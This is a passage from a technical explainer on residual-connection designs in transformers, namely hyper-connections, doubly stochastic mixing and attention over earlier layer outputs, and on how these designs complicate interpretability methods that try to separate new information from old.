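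To fix this, they make each $M^{\ell}$ doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. For example, suppose a vector $v$ is initially present only in the first of two streams, and each sub-layer moves 10% of each stream into the other. After ten sub-layers, the first stream holds about $0.55v$ and the second about $0.45v$, so the total is still $v$.

More generally, the column sums guarantee that the total over all streams, $s^{\ell}$, follows an almost ordinary residual equation:

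$$s^{\ell} = s^{\ell-1} + \Big(\sum_i \omega^{\ell}_i\Big) F^{\ell} .$$

If the model adds up its streams before the unembedding, as Zhu and colleagues' does, direct logit attribution still works with one extra number per sub-layer. In practice this is approximate, because Xie and colleagues enforce the constraint by alternately rescaling columns and rows 20 times, which leaves the column sums slightly off. The largest gain over many sub-layers reached about 1.6, and *mHC-lite* identifies this accumulating error as a weakness of the method.

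The constrained version's loss was 0.021 lower than the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model's, and its training took 6.7% longer. It scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 48.9 for unconstrained hyper-connections and 43.8 for the ordinary design. On MATH, the scores were 26.0, 26.4 and 22.0, in the same order. Xie and colleagues also mention large-scale training inside DeepSeek, but they do not name a model.

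It is less clear that the mixing matrix is responsible. Xie and colleagues switched on the learned parts of unconstrained hyper-connections one after another, starting with the mixing matrix, which accounted for 0.022 of the total loss reduction of 0.027. But *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing the mixing largely preserved quality. The two findings are compatible because Xie and colleagues did not test learned reading and writing weights without the mixing.

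Their first step also isolates a different ability from the one the name suggests. If the streams start as copies and the model reads from and writes to all of them equally, they can diverge only if some rows of $M$ do not sum to 1. The gain would then depend on old contributions fading or growing at different rates in different streams, which the doubly stochastic constraint rules out.

*GHC* (2026) calls the version without mixing "identity hyper-connections". With $M^{\ell} = I$, each stream is again a plain running total, and what a sub-layer writes to it stays there with a fixed weight.

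### Attention over earlier outputs

One can also dispense with the running total. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, let each sub-layer take its own weighted average of all earlier outputs. In the formulation given by *Depth Memory* (2026), with $F^0$ as the token's embedding, the input to sub-layer $k$ is

$$y^{k} = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \alpha_{kj}\, F^{j}, \qquad \alpha_{kj} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_k \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(F^{j})\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \exp\!\big(q_k \cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(F^{i})\big)} .$$

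The method applies attention across depth instead of across positions. The weights differ between sub-layers because each sub-layer $k$ has its own learned vector $q_k$, and they differ between tokens because the outputs do.

In this design, sub-layer 10 can give sub-layer 3's output a weight near zero, and sub-layer 20 can still use it. No component has to cancel that output to hide it from one sub-layer or to make room for other outputs. However, the weights always sum to 1, so raising the weight of one output lowers the weights of the others. If three earlier outputs have equal scores, each has a weight of 1/3. If the next output's exponential term is three times as large as each of theirs, it gets a weight of 1/2 and each of the others falls to 1/6.

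Keeping every earlier output uses a lot of memory, so the block version sums the outputs within each group of layers and attends to these totals, along with the running total of the current group. Information from different groups is then separable, but information within a group is still mixed.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, on 1.4 trillion tokens and report better results on every task they evaluated. According to a third-party copy of their project summary, the gains ranged from 0.9 points on the Chinese test CMMLU to 7.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The sizes of layer outputs also became more uniform across depth. This fits Heimersheim and Turner's explanation of why the norm of the ordinary stream grows. Layers that can directly reduce the weight of old outputs would have less need to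 overshadow them with larger ones. But the new design also changes how gradients reach each layer, so this isn't a clean test of that explanation.

The released Kimi Linear model is the same size as that experimental model but uses ordinary residual addition, according to Raschka's explanatory article, also titled *Attention Residuals*. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter language model that uses the block version, with four transformer layers in each group.

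### Old information with a variable weight

In all these designs, the input to sub-layer $k$ is still a sum over earlier outputs. They differ in the weight that sub-layer $j$'s output receives:

| Design | Weight of output $j$ in the input to sub-layer $k$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary residual stream | $1$ |
| Hyper-connections | $\rho^{k} M^{k-1} \cdots M^{j+1} \omega^{j}$ |
| Hyper-connections with identity mixing | $\rho^{k} \omega^{j}$ |
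| Attention residuals, without grouping | $\alpha_{kj}$ |

Each weight is a single number, so mixing changes the length of an old contribution, and possibly its sign, but does not rotate it. A feature that sub-layer 3 wrote along some direction still lies along that direction when sub-layer 20 reads it. (*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) runs several independent softmaxes over depth. If each of them governs its own part of the vector, an old output can change direction too.)

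The methods for separating new from old information need more care. With hyper-connections, subtracting the state before a sub-layer from the state after it no longer isolates what the sub-layer wrote:

$$X^{\ell} - X^{\ell-1} = \big(M^{\ell} - I\big) X^{\ell-1} + \omega^{\ell} F^{\ell} .$$

The first term contains only old information that has moved between streams or changed in strength. To isolate the new component under the addition definition, one has to record $M^{\ell}$ for each token and subtract $M^{\ell} X^{\ell-1}$ instead. With attention residuals, the difference between successive inputs also includes changes in the weights, so it no longer equals the most recent output. *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that this difference and the output are the same in an ordinary transformer, and asks which of them later layers should attend to.

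In a regression, such changes can look like new information. Suppose a layer adds no new information. It keeps the old state at full strength on half of all tokens and halves it on the rest. If the old state averages zero and doesn't predict which tokens have it halved, the best linear fit multiplies it by 0.75 on every token. The fit is then always off by a quarter of the old state, and this error makes up 10% of the new state's variance, which would count as new under the prediction definition.

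Hyper-connections can also lower the cosine similarity between layers' inputs without any layer writing new information. If one stream contains (1, 0) and another contains (0, 1), a layer that reads the first and a layer that reads the second receive inputs with a cosine similarity of 0. Zhu and colleagues found that inputs to neighbouring layers were much less alike with hyper-connections than in an ordinary OLMo model, and they concluded that each layer has more impact, but some of that difference could come from layers reading different streams.

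Mixing whole streams cannot erase one feature and keep the others in the same stream. A residual connection designed for that purpose would need to act on a direction. Let $k$ be a vector of length one that the layer selects, $v$ the strength it wants along $k$, and $\beta$ a number between 0 and 1. An update that explicitly erases and writes is

$$x' = \big(I - \beta k k^{\top}\big)\, x + \beta v k .$$

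With $\beta = 1$, $v$ replaces the old value along $k$, and everything perpendicular to $k$ stays the same. The connection acts directly on the stream, so it removes the right amount even though the sub-layer receives only a normalised copy.

Suppose the old reading is 3 and the layer sets it to 5. In the equation, the layer discards the 3 and writes $5k$, so the carried-forward component contains nothing along $k$. Subtracting the old state from the new one gives an update of $2k$, which looks like the layer strengthened an existing feature. An ordinary transformer that added $2k$ would end up with the same vector.
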